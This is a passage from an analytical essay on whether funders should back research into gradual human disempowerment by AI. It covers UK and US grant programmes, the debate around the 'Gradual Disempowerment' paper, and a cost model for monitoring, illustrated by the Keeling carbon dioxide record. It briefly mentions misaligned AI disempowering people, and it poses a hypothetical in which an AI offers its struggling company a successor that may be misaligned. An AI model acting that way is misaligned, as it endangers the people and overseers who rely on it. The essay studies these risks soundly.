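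The Institute narrowed this broad scope in two ways. First, it wanted work on the next two to five years and was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer. An applicant worried about an economy that no longer needs people would have had to argue that the process would become visible by about 2029. Second, it wanted practical proposals. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), successful proposals would be "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable", and the earlier guidance had given priority to "concrete, actionable approaches". Of everything in the British documents, these criteria come closest to a stated test of tractability.

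The AI Safety Institute made this test easier to pass by defining success generously. Its main criteria for the first phase included finding promising directions for larger grants and building a shared understanding of the field. No team had to show that it had reduced a risk. The Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* set a 12-month spending period and described the awards as exploratory or proof-of-concept grants.

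More than 300 teams applied. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that over 150 outside reviewers helped cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed the shortlist, and the Institute chose the final 20. Funding every shortlisted project at the maximum would have cost £16.4m, almost twice the £8.5m available. That figure overstates the supply of good proposals, because the Institute had reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random. Still, the field lacked money more than people, since over 300 teams had applied for 20 grants.

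### What the 20 projects study

The Institute published the projects' titles and a short description of the main themes. Sorted on that basis, and by main subject only, the portfolio looks like this:

| Main subject | Projects | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| A named sector or public service | 8 | Investment, health care, courts, the public sector, telecoms, driverless vehicles, high-hazard industry, operators of machinery such as ships |
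| Information and privacy | 4 | Disinformation during security incidents, the reliability of content, wearable devices, locating people from photographs |
| The AI systems themselves | 5 | Agents that operate computers, confidential processing, how AI should make hard choices, cooperation between agents (two projects) |
| Resilience across sectors | 3 | Learning from AI incidents, workplace skills against systemic risks, accountability |
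| Loss of human influence across society | 0 | |

Other people might put a few projects in different rows. For example, it is hard to tell from the title of the accountability project, led from the University of East Anglia, what the team would do. But no one could reasonably put any of the projects in the last row.

Four projects come close. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London leads the one on workplace skills. The others cover training for people who work alongside automated machinery, AI in the public sector, and AI agents in judicial decisions. Each could show whether people in one setting keep the ability to judge for themselves, which is a small part of the larger question. If all four received the maximum, their grants total £800,000, a fifth of the first phase's funding.

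Structural risk in the broader sense received more support than gradual disempowerment. Three projects, including the one on telecoms, study how AI agents compete or cooperate. The Institute wanted to know how collusion might emerge when no designer intended it. Such collusion fits Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk.

Projects on a named sector have an advantage because somebody is already responsible for that sector. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, co-leads the project on high-hazard industry. If the team finds that an AI system makes a chemical plant more dangerous, the regulator can change its guidance. If a team found that people were losing influence over the economy in general, no equivalent regulator would be responsible for responding. The demand for actionable work probably favoured projects on named sectors,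 but the Institute has not published the subjects of the roughly 280 unsuccessful applications, and few of them may have been about human influence.

Timing is another reason for caution, because applications closed on 26 November 2024, about two months before Kulveit and colleagues published "Gradual Disempowerment". Applicants could have drawn on older work by Dafoe, Christiano, or Critch and Russell, but they had no common name for the subject and no recent paper to cite.

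The promised second phase would have been the natural place for such work. By about mid-2025, the Institute's grants page described the programme's aims in the past tense, listed the 20 projects as under way and did not mention another phase. It is unclear what happened to the remaining £4.5m.

Stopping grants after one round harms monitoring more than most research, because monitoring depends on comparing results over time. After 12 months, a team surveying civil servants about the decisions they delegate to AI would have a tested questionnaire but only one set of answers. A team testing a safeguard for hospital software could finish its work in that time.

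### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the Institute launched a much larger fund, the Alignment Project, with over £15m for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* confirms the usual figures of £27m in total funding and 60 projects in the first round. In February 2026 the Institute described the £27m as funding available, but the website of *The Alignment Project* later said that more than £27m had been awarded in the first round. If £27m went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000.

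| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | £4m in the first phase, of £8.5m announced | £27m |
| Projects | 20 | 60 |
| Largest grant | £200,000 | £1m |
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 800 |
| Share funded | About 7% | About 7% |
| Source of the money | British government | Governments, companies and philanthropists |

The Alignment Project was therefore almost seven times as large as the first phase of the systemic grants. It funded three times as many projects and gave each more than twice as much on average. It was about three times as large as the full £8.5m that ministers had announced for the systemic grants.

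This gap came mostly from the programmes' different budgets, which don't depend on how individual proposals fared. The selection process gives little evidence that the Institute judged one problem more solvable than the other. It assessed alignment proposals for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. The first four match the criteria for the systemic grants almost word for word, and applicants to both programmes had about the same chance of success.

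Much of the alignment money also came from outside the government. OpenAI gave £5.6m, more than the entire first phase of the systemic grants. The other partners listed in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the partners' individual contributions are unpublished, apart from OpenAI's. People outside the coalition therefore cannot calculate how much British public money went to alignment, and comparing the £27m for alignment with the £4m for systemic grants gives only weak evidence of the government's own priorities.

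AI companies have an obvious reason to fund alignment research, since they need their products to follow instructions, but less reason to fund research on whether those products make citizens less necessary to the state. A public funder seeking partners will therefore tend to find more for alignment research, whatever it thinks of the other topic.

The Institute did prefer alignment in some respects. It had a team of alignment researchers who could advise grantees, and it helped shortlisted alignment applicants to "sharpen their theory of change". Under the published rules for the systemic grants, shortlisted applicants had to provide a budget, details of partners and information for background checks, and were offered only answers to questions and advice where possible. Help with the theory of change might have mattered a great deal to teams working on diffuse risks, because it is usually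 the weakest part of their proposals.

The new name also suggests a shift towards security. After adopting it, the Institute gave work on cyber-attacks and AI misuse as examples of what the Challenge Fund would support. Human control remained on the agenda in a narrower form. The UK government said the fund would support ways for people to reliably monitor AI systems and intervene as those systems take on complex decisions. Such controls can stop an individual system from acting badly, but they would not stop a ministry from gradually handing over all its decisions to systems that behave well.

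The AI Security Institute's call for *The Alignment Project* sought ways to reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned systems". Most work on gradual disempowerment would fall outside these terms, because people could lose influence even to systems that are perfectly aligned with the firms and agencies that use them. Some funded work does overlap with the topic. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received a grant that includes work on the design of institutions and rules around deployed AI.

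In February 2026 the government said that a second round of this better-funded programme would open that summer. By August, according to the project's website, the Institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Government programmes stall for many reasons, so the disappearance of the second phase of the systemic grants is weaker evidence of a special reluctance to fund work on societal risks than it first appears.

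### The United States and other governments

The US National Science Foundation runs ReDDDoT, a programme for the responsible design, development and deployment of technologies, and shares its cost with several foundations, including the Ford Foundation. Almeida (2026), in *AI Ethics Grants*, puts the first awards, made in 2025, at more than $18m for 44 teams, with larger grants of up to $1.5m over three years. Almeida writes for a company that sells help with grant applications, so these figures are less reliable than an official count.

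ReDDDoT asks teams to consider ethical and social effects from the start of a project. It covers biotechnology and disaster mitigation as well as AI, so less than $18m goes to AI. Even the full amount is under 3% of the NSF's annual spending on AI research, which Almeida puts at more than $700m. Projects usually focus on a technology that somebody is designing, so the programme suits a team building a fairer hiring tool better than one studying what happens when every employer uses such tools. A three-year grant would at least allow repeated measurement.

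Societal risk is marginal to the NSF's stated purpose for funding AI. The NSF says on its *Super Intelligence* page that its investments will lead to discoveries, bring them to American enterprise and build a workforce for "U.S. global leadership and economic competitiveness". A study of human influence could advance scientific knowledge, but it would contribute little to American enterprise or the workforce.

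AI Forge is a newer programme that the NSF runs with DARPA, the research agency of the US military, in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced 15 research challenges in three areas:

- interpretability, which means making the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people;
- control, which means showing that a system stays within set limits and keeping people in charge of more capable ones;
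- adversarial robustness, which means keeping systems reliable when an enemy attacks them.

The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, put the figure for AI Forge at $40m in a release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The programme's manager, Matthew Marge, told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3m or more, lasting up to a year, in a letter included in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

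DARPA justified the programme by arguing that private industry neglects many problems important for national security because solving them has no immediate commercial use. The same argument applies at least as well to structural risks, since no company profits from finding out whether citizens are losing influence. But Marge credits eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies with helping to develop the list. These people know where unreliable models would hinder their own work, but they had no particular reason to propose research on wages, elections or the dependence of governments on their citizens.

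The AI Forge programme aims at "meaningful human control" over future AI systems, by which it means officers' control over the systems under their command. Gradual disempowerment includes a different risk, that the public loses its control over the army. This could happen even if officers fully controlled every system, for example because the army no longer needed recruits.

Other governments have joined Britain's Alignment Project. Its supporters include Canada's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and the AI Safety Institute in Australia's industry department, so their contributions also go to research on misaligned systems.

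The Systemic AI Safety Grants, the Alignment Project and AI Forge do not list gradual disempowerment by name among their topics. This means little for the British systemic grants, because their call came before the paper on gradual disempowerment and covered several parts of the problem in other words. It means more for the two later programmes, whose organisers could have used the term but chose narrower subjects. However, those organisers had set out to fund alignment and national security, so the omission may reflect their remits more than any judgment about what research could achieve.

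## 2025: the gradual disempowerment paper and the dispute over what can be done

In January 2025 "Gradual Disempowerment" gave funders a named problem and a step-by-step account of its mechanism, which Dafoe, Christiano, and Critch and Russell had supplied only in parts. In July the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference, published an eleven-page version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Position papers argue for a view and need not report experiments. Publication therefore suggests that reviewers found the argument worth debating, but it did not test the argument. By then the debate was well under way, much of it in comment threads where the paper's authors answered critics.

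### How societies could stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today. People have some explicit control over these systems through voting and choosing what to buy, and some implicit control because the systems cannot run without them. A government that wants to clear a village, for example, needs police officers, clerks and drivers, any of whom may refuse. A firm has to treat its staff well enough that they stay. Much of this protection is a by-product of needing people, so it can disappear without anyone repealing a law.

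AI weakens people's implicit control by taking over their work. Competition drives the change, and early adopters see it as success. In 80,000 Hours' retelling of the argument, a financial firm whose AI trades better than people takes business from its rivals, which then adopt AI too. Later, a company's board may reject its AI's advice and see the share price fall because the AI had the better strategy. The directors can still legally overrule the AI, but they lose money whenever they do.

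A state can also come to need its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live off oil or other resources and so need little from their citizens. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue by taxing workers' wages and spending, and 20% by taxing companies. If half the workers stopped paying, it would lose 40% of its revenue. If AI companies came to supply 70% of the revenue and workers 30%, the same tax strike would cost it 15%, so citizens would have much less bargaining power even though their voting rights hadn't changed.

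AI may also worsen existing faults in these systems. Media companies have long had an incentive to publish whatever holds people's attention. With AI, they could make this material more addictive and eventually use it to change what people want and how they vote.

Losses in one system then spread to the others. Economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend. An AI company that supplied most of a state's revenue could ask for lighter regulation and spend its profits on persuading the public to accept it. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, gave a cultural example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. People might come to see supporting "legacy" humans as irresponsible if the resources that support one person could instead run many virtual beings who seemed more sympathetic and morally better.

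Today, voters can use the state to restrain companies, and consumers can boycott a company that has too much influence over the state. If people lost influence over the economy, the state and culture together, they would also lose these ways of correcting the problem. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that the loss could become effectively irreversible.

Critics dispute several of these steps. Some expect property rights to protect people, since shareholders and pensioners could live on AI profits without working. Raymond Douglas, the paper's second author, expects that these rights will not hold by default, and notes that many attempts to model the question assume they will. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the argument for economic disempowerment "unconvincing as stated", though it finds a version with moderately misaligned AI worth some consideration. *Why do we need social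 singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

These objections are about whether the danger is real. A funder who accepted them would think the subject less important, though no less tractable, and would give it little money even if a remedy were cheap and certain to work.

### The proposed responses and who could carry them out

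Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response: measuring influence, limiting AI influence, strengthening human influence, and aligning whole systems. The first column of the table lists the main responses, and the other columns contain inferences about what each would require.

| Response | Who would act | With what power | How success would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure human and AI influence | Statistical offices, universities | Publishing; some offices can oblige firms to answer | A consistent series over several years |
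| Plan how to identify warning signs | Governments, research institutes | Setting thresholds in advance | People recognise a decline early enough to respond |
| Require human oversight | Legislatures, regulators | Fines, licences | People catch and reverse bad decisions |
| Tax AI revenue progressively | Finance ministries, parliaments | Taxation, within one country | Households keep their share of income |
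| Encourage norms that favour human agency | Schools, unions, media, religious bodies | Persuasion | Hard to separate from other cultural change |
| Make democratic processes more robust | Parliaments, election authorities | Changing procedures | Policy still changes when voters change their minds |
| Keep AI systems understandable | Developers, large buyers | Refusing to release or to buy | Outsiders can correctly predict what a system will do |
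| Build AI delegates that represent people | Developers, perhaps with public money | Designing and distributing products | People with a delegate get better terms than people without one |
| Research the alignment of whole societies | Researchers, funders | Publishing | No agreed test |

Someone could act on most of these responses now. For instance, a parliament could require a named official to approve every refusal of a welfare benefit. An official who had to approve 400 refusals in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, so the rule might achieve nothing. A regulator could test this by adding deliberately wrong refusals to the pile and counting how many the official caught. The test would show whether this one safeguard worked, though not whether people in general were keeping their influence.

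Responses can also conflict. A tax on AI revenue could fund an income for households after their wages disappeared. But it would also make the state's budget more dependent on AI companies, which is one way citizens would lose influence, according to the paper. The tax's designers would have to decide who controlled the money, and might give citizens a direct claim on it that a government could not easily withdraw.

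The doubts about tractability are much better founded for norms and the alignment of whole societies than for oversight rules. No particular body is responsible for norms, and people have not agreed on how to recognise an aligned society. A funder that applied these doubts to every response would be rejecting oversight rules because of weaknesses in more speculative work.

### Douglas's list of projects

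In May 2025 Douglas published a list of concrete research projects, because many readers of the paper had asked about solutions. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. He also promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received, and later recorded that seven had arrived.

Three of the projects are specific enough to estimate a budget for. Douglas most wished he could work on the first himself, which was to find indicators of gradual disempowerment and legal barriers that would be useful and feasible. He also suggested studying how power shifted between groups in the past and what part technology played. The third project was to simulate societies of hundreds of AI agents to see how ideas spread among them and whether they could escape from arrangements that were stable but bad for everyone.

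The following budgets are invented, and assume that a researcher costs $10,000 a month.

| Project | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Two researchers spend six months drafting indicators and testing them on 500 managers, at $60 per interview | $150,000 |
| Historical shifts in power | One historian spends four months on each of three cases | $120,000 |
| Simulated societies | Two researchers spend six months on 100 simulations, each with 300 agents making 200 decisions at one cent per decision | $180,000 |

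All three would cost $450,000, less than the average grant from Britain's Alignment Project. Each could also produce something others could use. If the historian found that groups kept their influence only where they had won legal protection before losing their economic role, campaigners would have a reason to seek such protection early. The simulations are riskier to fund, because agents built from language models may reproduce what people have written about societies rather than how societies behave.

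The list is good evidence that there is useful research to fund. It is weaker evidence that anyone could prevent gradual disempowerment, and Douglas did not claim otherwise. He mostly limited the list to research questions, and expected much of the eventual work to be building things and changing policy. His best guess was that people would have to wait for aligned early AGI systems to develop a theory of how to align a civilisation, although he saw no harm in trying beforehand.

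Another proposal on the list was to develop AI that complements people instead of replacing them. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked how this would help if full automation soon followed anyway. He thought that, at best, it would delay automation a little or make people more productive until then.

Douglas agreed that full automation was probably the default outcome. But he thought the period in which a person working with AI outperforms AI alone would be especially useful for getting things done, and so worth extending. He also suspected that developers pursued fully autonomous agents partly because they were an obvious target, and that better alternatives might draw away some of that effort. Greenblatt doubted that this would delay full automation more than marginally, because making AI more useful to people would also attract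 more investment in AI generally.

Douglas ended by guessing that he gave more weight than Greenblatt did to AI's effects on society and thought its eventual form easier to influence. Greenblatt's objection is a doubt about tractability, because it concerns how much the work would change the outcome. But neither of them had an estimate of the delay. Douglas had defended the work as neglected without claiming that it was the most important work to do.

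### Leaving the problem to aligned AI

Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposed that everyone have an AI representative aligned with their interests. This representative could invest a person's savings as skilfully as larger investors do, or warn voters that they were about to lose control of their government. He thought this would resolve most of the problem, and that such systems could later do the research on aligning civilisation that people now find difficult.

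Greenblatt suggested making these representatives possible by requiring AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models. The firms would then compete over how faithfully each model served its user. He compared this to rules that separate parts of the telecoms industry so that competitors can use the same network. AI companies could keep roughly the same profits, which might reduce their opposition. Somebody would still have to prevent people from using the retrained models to make biological weapons.

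Greenblatt wrote the post in about an hour and a half and presented it as a set of quick guesses, but it names a policy and describes how regulators could enforce it. So although he was sceptical of many popular interventions, he still thought something could be done.

Commenters on Greenblatt's post doubted that personal representatives would arrive in time. One argued that companies and governments with expert staff will get more out of AI than ordinary people as long as the results depend on the user's skill, and that by the time they don't, AI may be able to do without workers too. The same commenter asked who would pay to run a loyal AI for everyone, and what it could do for someone with no job or bargaining power. Another worried that a citizen with a single, weaker model would face a government running tens of thousands of stronger ones.

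Another commenter replied to the first of these critics that the powerful are not a single group. Political factions and companies with their own AI would often obstruct one another, which might leave room for ordinary people. That is plausible, but rival elites can also agree to ignore people none of them needs.

A related dispute concerns corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction from its user. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that corrigible AI would solve gradual disempowerment because it works like an extension of the person using it. But the system's loyalty would help only if its user could act on its advice. An AI adviser that also had to obey the government might tell a citizen that the state needed radical reform and then decline to help bring it about.

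The case for waiting is that people will be able to solve the problem more easily later, not that it cannot be solved. This is somewhat persuasive for abstract theory, as Douglas's own guess shows, but much less so for legislation, because voters may find it easier to win protection while the economy still depends on them.

### Competition and the limits of a warning

On a more pessimistic view, even a clear warning would change nothing, because each firm or country would still lose by holding back alone. Suppose that keeping people in charge of important decisions costs a firm 5% of its revenue, and that its profit margin is 4%. If the firm does this voluntarily, it makes a loss, however clear the warning was. If a law imposes the same cost on its competitors too, they can all raise prices and stay in business.

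But a national law does not bind foreign competitors, and Douglas himself accepted part of the pessimistic case. He thought rules against gradual disempowerment were crucial in the short run but basically doomed in the long run, when AI would be far more capable than people. On this view, regulation delays the problem, and the delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to find a more lasting remedy.

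Douglas also objected to treating competition as the whole problem. Some technologies, such as certain drugs, can lead people to harm themselves even when nobody gains a competitive advantage. He therefore wanted someone to work out which parts of the problem a world government with power over competition would solve. The answer would help funders judge how much to expect from a treaty.

Rudolf Laine, co-author of the essay "The Intelligence Curse", questioned whether competition fully determines what developers build. In his reply to Greenblatt, he judged that culture and past choices account for closer to 50% of the race towards autonomous AGI than 5%. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that full automation provides more than 99% of AI's value because people would otherwise have to keep handling the many unusual cases. On this view, companies that chose AI that only assisted people would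 give up nearly all of the gain. Neither Laine nor the commenter supported their percentage with measurements.

This is the best of the sceptical arguments for thinking the problem intractable, because more researchers would not remove a firm's incentive to undercut its rivals. But it shows only that voluntary restraint by individual firms or countries is likely to fail, as one would expect from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of a structural risk. To conclude that the whole problem is intractable, a funder must also believe that binding agreements are unachievable and that no form of AI can keep people useful at an acceptable cost. The commenters guessed at whether such AI is possible, and nobody in the exchange had studied whether binding agreements could be achieved.

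### Whether other people will act in time

In March 2025 a new research group called Forethought announced itself on the EA Forum. It planned to study how to manage the transition to superintelligent AI, and one reader asked whether this included ways to avoid gradual disempowerment. A member of Forethought's team replied that it did, and that two colleagues were quite worried about the problem. The team member was less convinced that work on it was valuable, and gave three reasons:

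- people would probably foresee the bad scenarios and act to stop them, especially with help from advanced AI;
- the more likely scenarios might be strange without being particularly bad;
- where the outcomes were bad, it seemed "particularly hard to steer the course of history away from them".

David Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, answered these points in turn. He thought that many people, including those in AI safety, were already failing to see the danger, and that seeing it would not be enough, because everyone could recognise a bad outcome and still have an incentive to contribute to it. He regarded the first reason as a version of the fallacy that somebody else will solve any real problem, and the second as a possible crux of the disagreement.

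He thought they might agree on the third. He summarised the other view as saying that the problem would not stay neglected and was "not tractable". He himself thought it was currently neglected, "could require a lot of work to become tractable", and was important enough to justify that work. The Forethought member had not used the word "tractable", but the summary was a fair reading of a claim about how hard it would be to change history.

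The sceptic's reasons are consistent if they apply to different cases. They seem to conflict because people who can stop the bad scenarios can evidently steer history. But there might, for example, be ten ways in which people could gradually lose influence. If society notices seven of them and responds without help from philanthropists, and two are impossible to stop, extra funding can make a difference only in the remaining one. Krueger in effect replies that society would deal with far fewer than seven, and that research could turn some of the supposedly hopeless cases into ones where funding helps.

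Karnofsky had assumed in 2016 that people could respond to AI's social effects as they appeared. But 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which the first users of AI prosper, and signs of trouble may appear only after people have lost much of their ability to respond. If that account is right, waiting for visible harm is a poor strategy, though acting earlier might not work either. It is a separate question whether repeated measurement could provide an earlier signal, and whether anyone would use it.

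The sceptical team member did see one practical consequence, but was very unsure about it. The more likely these scenarios were, the stronger the case for developing AGI in a single project, perhaps run by several countries, instead of leaving it to many competing companies and states. In his list, Douglas guessed that concentrating development in one nationalised laboratory would probably reduce racing and the risk of misalignment, but might make a coup easier and leave citizens weaker against the state.

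Forethought's launch post reported that progress on unusual, neglected ideas had been "surprisingly tractable". This meant progress in research, which is much easier than changing the course of history. A funder could share the team member's pessimism about the outcome and still expect a year's work to produce useful findings, including some about whether the pessimism was justified.

### The competing claim of alignment research

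Greenblatt worked on other dangers mainly because he considered them worse. He thought AI systems that act against their developers' intent were quite likely to disempower everyone, and that war, terrorism or an accidental release of biological weapons could kill many people. He doubted that gradual disempowerment would do either, although he found it plausible that power would become concentrated in a smaller group. Because this is a judgment about importance, a better list of interventions would not necessarily change it.

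Laine replied that some work aims to interrupt a clear path to catastrophe, while other work protects the conditions that make societies function. He thought people had been right to resist communism in the 1950s, before anyone had settled which system would bring higher living standards. His example benefits from hindsight, and the opponents of communism at least knew which governments they were opposing. But it shows why funders should be careful about demanding a complete chain of events leading to catastrophe before funding any work.

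Duvenaud argues that alignment research could succeed and still leave gradual disempowerment unsolved. Competition might undermine alignment too. For example, a company facing bankruptcy might accept its trustworthy AI's offer to build a successor that would defeat every rival but has a one-in-ten chance of being misaligned. Research on the competitive pressure behind that choice would then reduce the risk that Greenblatt considers most serious.

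Greenblatt may still be right that misalignment is the larger danger, but it would not follow that the next dollar should go to it, because alignment is far less neglected. His post does not compare where the next dollar would do more good, because he was explaining his choice of work and recommending interventions for people with different worries.

### Research first

80,000 Hours examined the same uncertainty in an exploratory profile and concluded that gradual disempowerment was potentially very important. It wanted more people to clarify the problem and "perhaps" work out how to address it. It was very unsure how likely the scenarios were, partly because they were hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds.

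It lists four arguments against treating the problem as pressing: advanced AI will help to solve the problem by default, existential catastrophe is very unlikely without scheming AI, the outcome might not be so bad, and there may be no good solutions. Only the last is directly about tractability. The other three closely match the doubts of Greenblatt and the Forethought member. People who explained in writing why they gave the subject low priority cited tractability as one reason among several, and often not the first.

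For now, 80,000 Hours guesses that research is the best way to help, and it suggests backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science as well as AI. It expects policy careers to become important once people better understand the threat and its possible solutions. Starting with research is reasonable for responses that nobody yet knows how to design, such as aligning a whole society. A funder could support a few small projects on them and stop if several capable teams found nothing that survived competition. That would be good evidence that the problem is intractable, but in 2025 nobody had yet tried hard enough to produce such evidence.

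The same order is riskier for oversight rules, because legislatures already have the power to act and Douglas expects the useful period to be short. A lawyer who could draft and test such a rule now might do better to start before historians and economists agree about the threat.

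## 2025 to 2026: whether to pay for monitoring when no policy response is ready

Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring human and AI influence, and the project Douglas most wished he could do himself was finding indicators for it. But if an index of human influence fell sharply next year, nobody could say what law a parliament would pass in response. Funders therefore have to decide whether a warning is worth paying for before anyone is ready to act on it. Scientists who measured carbon dioxide and ozone in the atmosphere faced a similar problem for decades, and their experience helps test the arguments for paying early.

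### What a warning is worth

The value of information depends on whether some possible result would lead somebody to act differently. For example, an index of human influence is worthless for deciding whether to tax AI revenue if the finance ministry would introduce the tax whatever the index showed, or would never introduce it.

For a warning of gradual disempowerment to pay off, people must really be losing influence, and the monitoring must reveal this in time when they would otherwise have missed it. Somebody must then use a policy lever, and the lever must prevent some of the loss. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply:

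expected net benefit = (chance that the harm is under way × added chance of detecting it in time × chance that someone then uses a lever × loss averted) − expected cost of false alarms − cost of monitoring

The added chance of detection is how much monitoring raises the probability of detecting the trend in time. If that probability is 30% with only journalists and labour statistics, and 50% with a monitoring programme as well, the programme adds 20 percentage points.

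Suppose, for illustration, that such a programme costs $20m, there is a 10% chance that the harm is under way, and a timely response would avert a loss of $10bn. Ignoring false alarms, the expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.20 × $10bn, or $200m, multiplied by the chance that someone acts on the findings. The grant breaks even if that chance is 10%. A funder that requires a fivefold return needs a 50% chance, and one that requires a tenfold return needs certainty. Open Philanthropy was informally asking about this chance in 2024 when it asked whether a project's findings would have "concrete implications".

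The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss. A funder that valued the loss at $1tn would have an expected return of ten times its money even at a 1% chance of action. But nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance when the policy does not exist yet, so very high stakes would seem to justify almost any monitoring programme, however poor. Comparing monitoring with other work against the same danger is more useful, because the size of the loss then affects both equally.

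False alarms raise the required chance of action. Suppose the programme has a 10% chance of signalling that people are losing influence when they are not, and that a mistaken policy would cost $1bn. A government that readily acts on true warnings will also act on false ones, so the same chance of action applies to both. The expected cost of false alarms is then $90m (0.90 × 0.10 × $1bn) multiplied by that chance. Late detection also raises the required chance. If the warning comes so late that a response averts only half the loss, the benefit falls from $200m to $100m.

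| Case | Benefit if action is certain | Chance of action needed to break even | Needed for five times the money | Needed for ten times the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timely, no false alarms | $200m | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Timely, with false alarms | $110m | 18% | 91% | Impossible |
| Late, no false alarms | $100m | 20% | 100% | Impossible |
| Late, with false alarms | $10m | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

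If the mistaken policy cost more than about $2.2bn, even a timely programme would do more harm than good on average, even if it cost nothing to run. Its operators can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but this delays true warnings.

Choosing what should trigger an alarm is also hard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and notes that a low value describes only the situation when the assessment is made. Disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain influence, and deciding which kinds of influence matter involves value judgments. A tax office that hands most of its returns to AI would score lower on a simple index of delegation, but it might be able to take the work back within a month. An index that also measures whether people can take decisions back should therefore produce fewer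 false alarms.

The chance of action in the formula is the chance at the time the warning arrives, which may be many years after the grant. Monitoring could therefore be worthwhile before a policy response is ready. It might create demand for a response, record a baseline that nobody could reconstruct later, guide research, or show that the fear was wrong.

### Carbon dioxide: an early warning and a slow response

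Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, in 1958. Within a few years he had found a regular seasonal cycle on top of a steady rise, which he attributed to the burning of fossil fuels. Sundquist and Keeling (2009), in *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record*, recount how quickly the result reached the top of the US government. In 1965 a report by presidential advisers used it to predict future levels of the gas and recommended at least several more decades of measurement. (The second author is Keeling's son Ralph, who took over the programme.)

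The record shaped research. By the early 1970s it had helped launch international programmes on how rising carbon dioxide affects the climate, and it became a standard test for models of where the gas goes. Measurements and modelling in the 1970s and 1980s showed that 50% to 60% of industrial emissions stayed in the air.

The carbon dioxide record did much less to bring about a policy response. Keeling had found about 310 parts per million in remote air in the 1950s. According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons*, the level in 2005 was around 378. Governments did not agree on binding emissions targets until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, almost four decades after the measurements began. They might have acted even later without the record, so it was not necessarily a failure. But a president's advisers had reliable evidence of the rise by 1965, and demand for a policy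 response still grew very slowly. Cutting emissions meant changing most of the economy, and each country would bear the full cost of its own cuts while sharing the benefit with everyone else. A country that restrains its use of AI could face the same problem.

The case for preserving a baseline is mixed. Scientists later reconstructed 400,000 years of carbon dioxide levels from polar ice, so without Keeling they could still have learned the pre-industrial level, but they would have had a much poorer record of the recent rise. Roger Revelle, who brought Keeling to Scripps, had favoured large surveys about every ten years. Scripps argues that with so few measurements, people could have doubted whether the early and late ones were consistent and whether the rise was just a random fluctuation. Scripps runs the programme and has an interest in defending continuous measurement, but a few measurements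 would have been easier to dismiss.

Continuous measurement was hard to fund. Budget cuts by Congress interrupted the record in 1964, and Sundquist and Keeling think it would probably have ended then if Keeling had not fought for it. Its steadiest support was a series of two- to three-year grants from the NSF. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials at the NSF and at NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, repeatedly tried to transfer all such measurements to NOAA. The Department of Energy helped keep the Scripps programme alive, but at one point it required two new discoveries a year, even though the job was to measure the same thing in the same way.

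The Keeling Curve CO2 measurements needed only modest funding. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* reports that Ralph Keeling received about $700,000 a year until the NSF stopped its funding, and then managed on about $350,000. Nature's *Keeling curve CO2 monitoring project draws a decent donation* reports that Eric and Wendy Schmidt later gave $500,000 over five years. At $700,000 a year, the $20m in the illustration would pay for more than 28 years of measurement.

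Scripps says winning over expert reviewers was easier than coping with agencies' changing priorities. A reviewer quoted in CO2.earth's *1958 background CO2 and the Keeling Curve* called monitoring "science's Cinderella", unloved and badly paid. Revkin's *A Vital Challenge* describes how Ralph Keeling has since brought together scientists from other fields in the Keeling Foundation to defend long-term observation. Philanthropists change their priorities too. Coefficient Giving, for example, has closed its Forecasting Fund. Charles David Keeling's career shows that short grants can sustain a long series of measurements, but only if somebody capable is willing to spend decades applying for them.

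The programme also survived a measurement error. In the early 1970s the scientists discovered that their reference gases had made every reading 2.5 to 4 parts per million too low. Most earlier conclusions stood because they relied on changes between readings, and the error affected all the readings. An index of human influence could be useful in the same way, even if nobody agreed on its absolute level, provided that researchers asked the same questions every year.

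### Ozone: a late warning and a quick response

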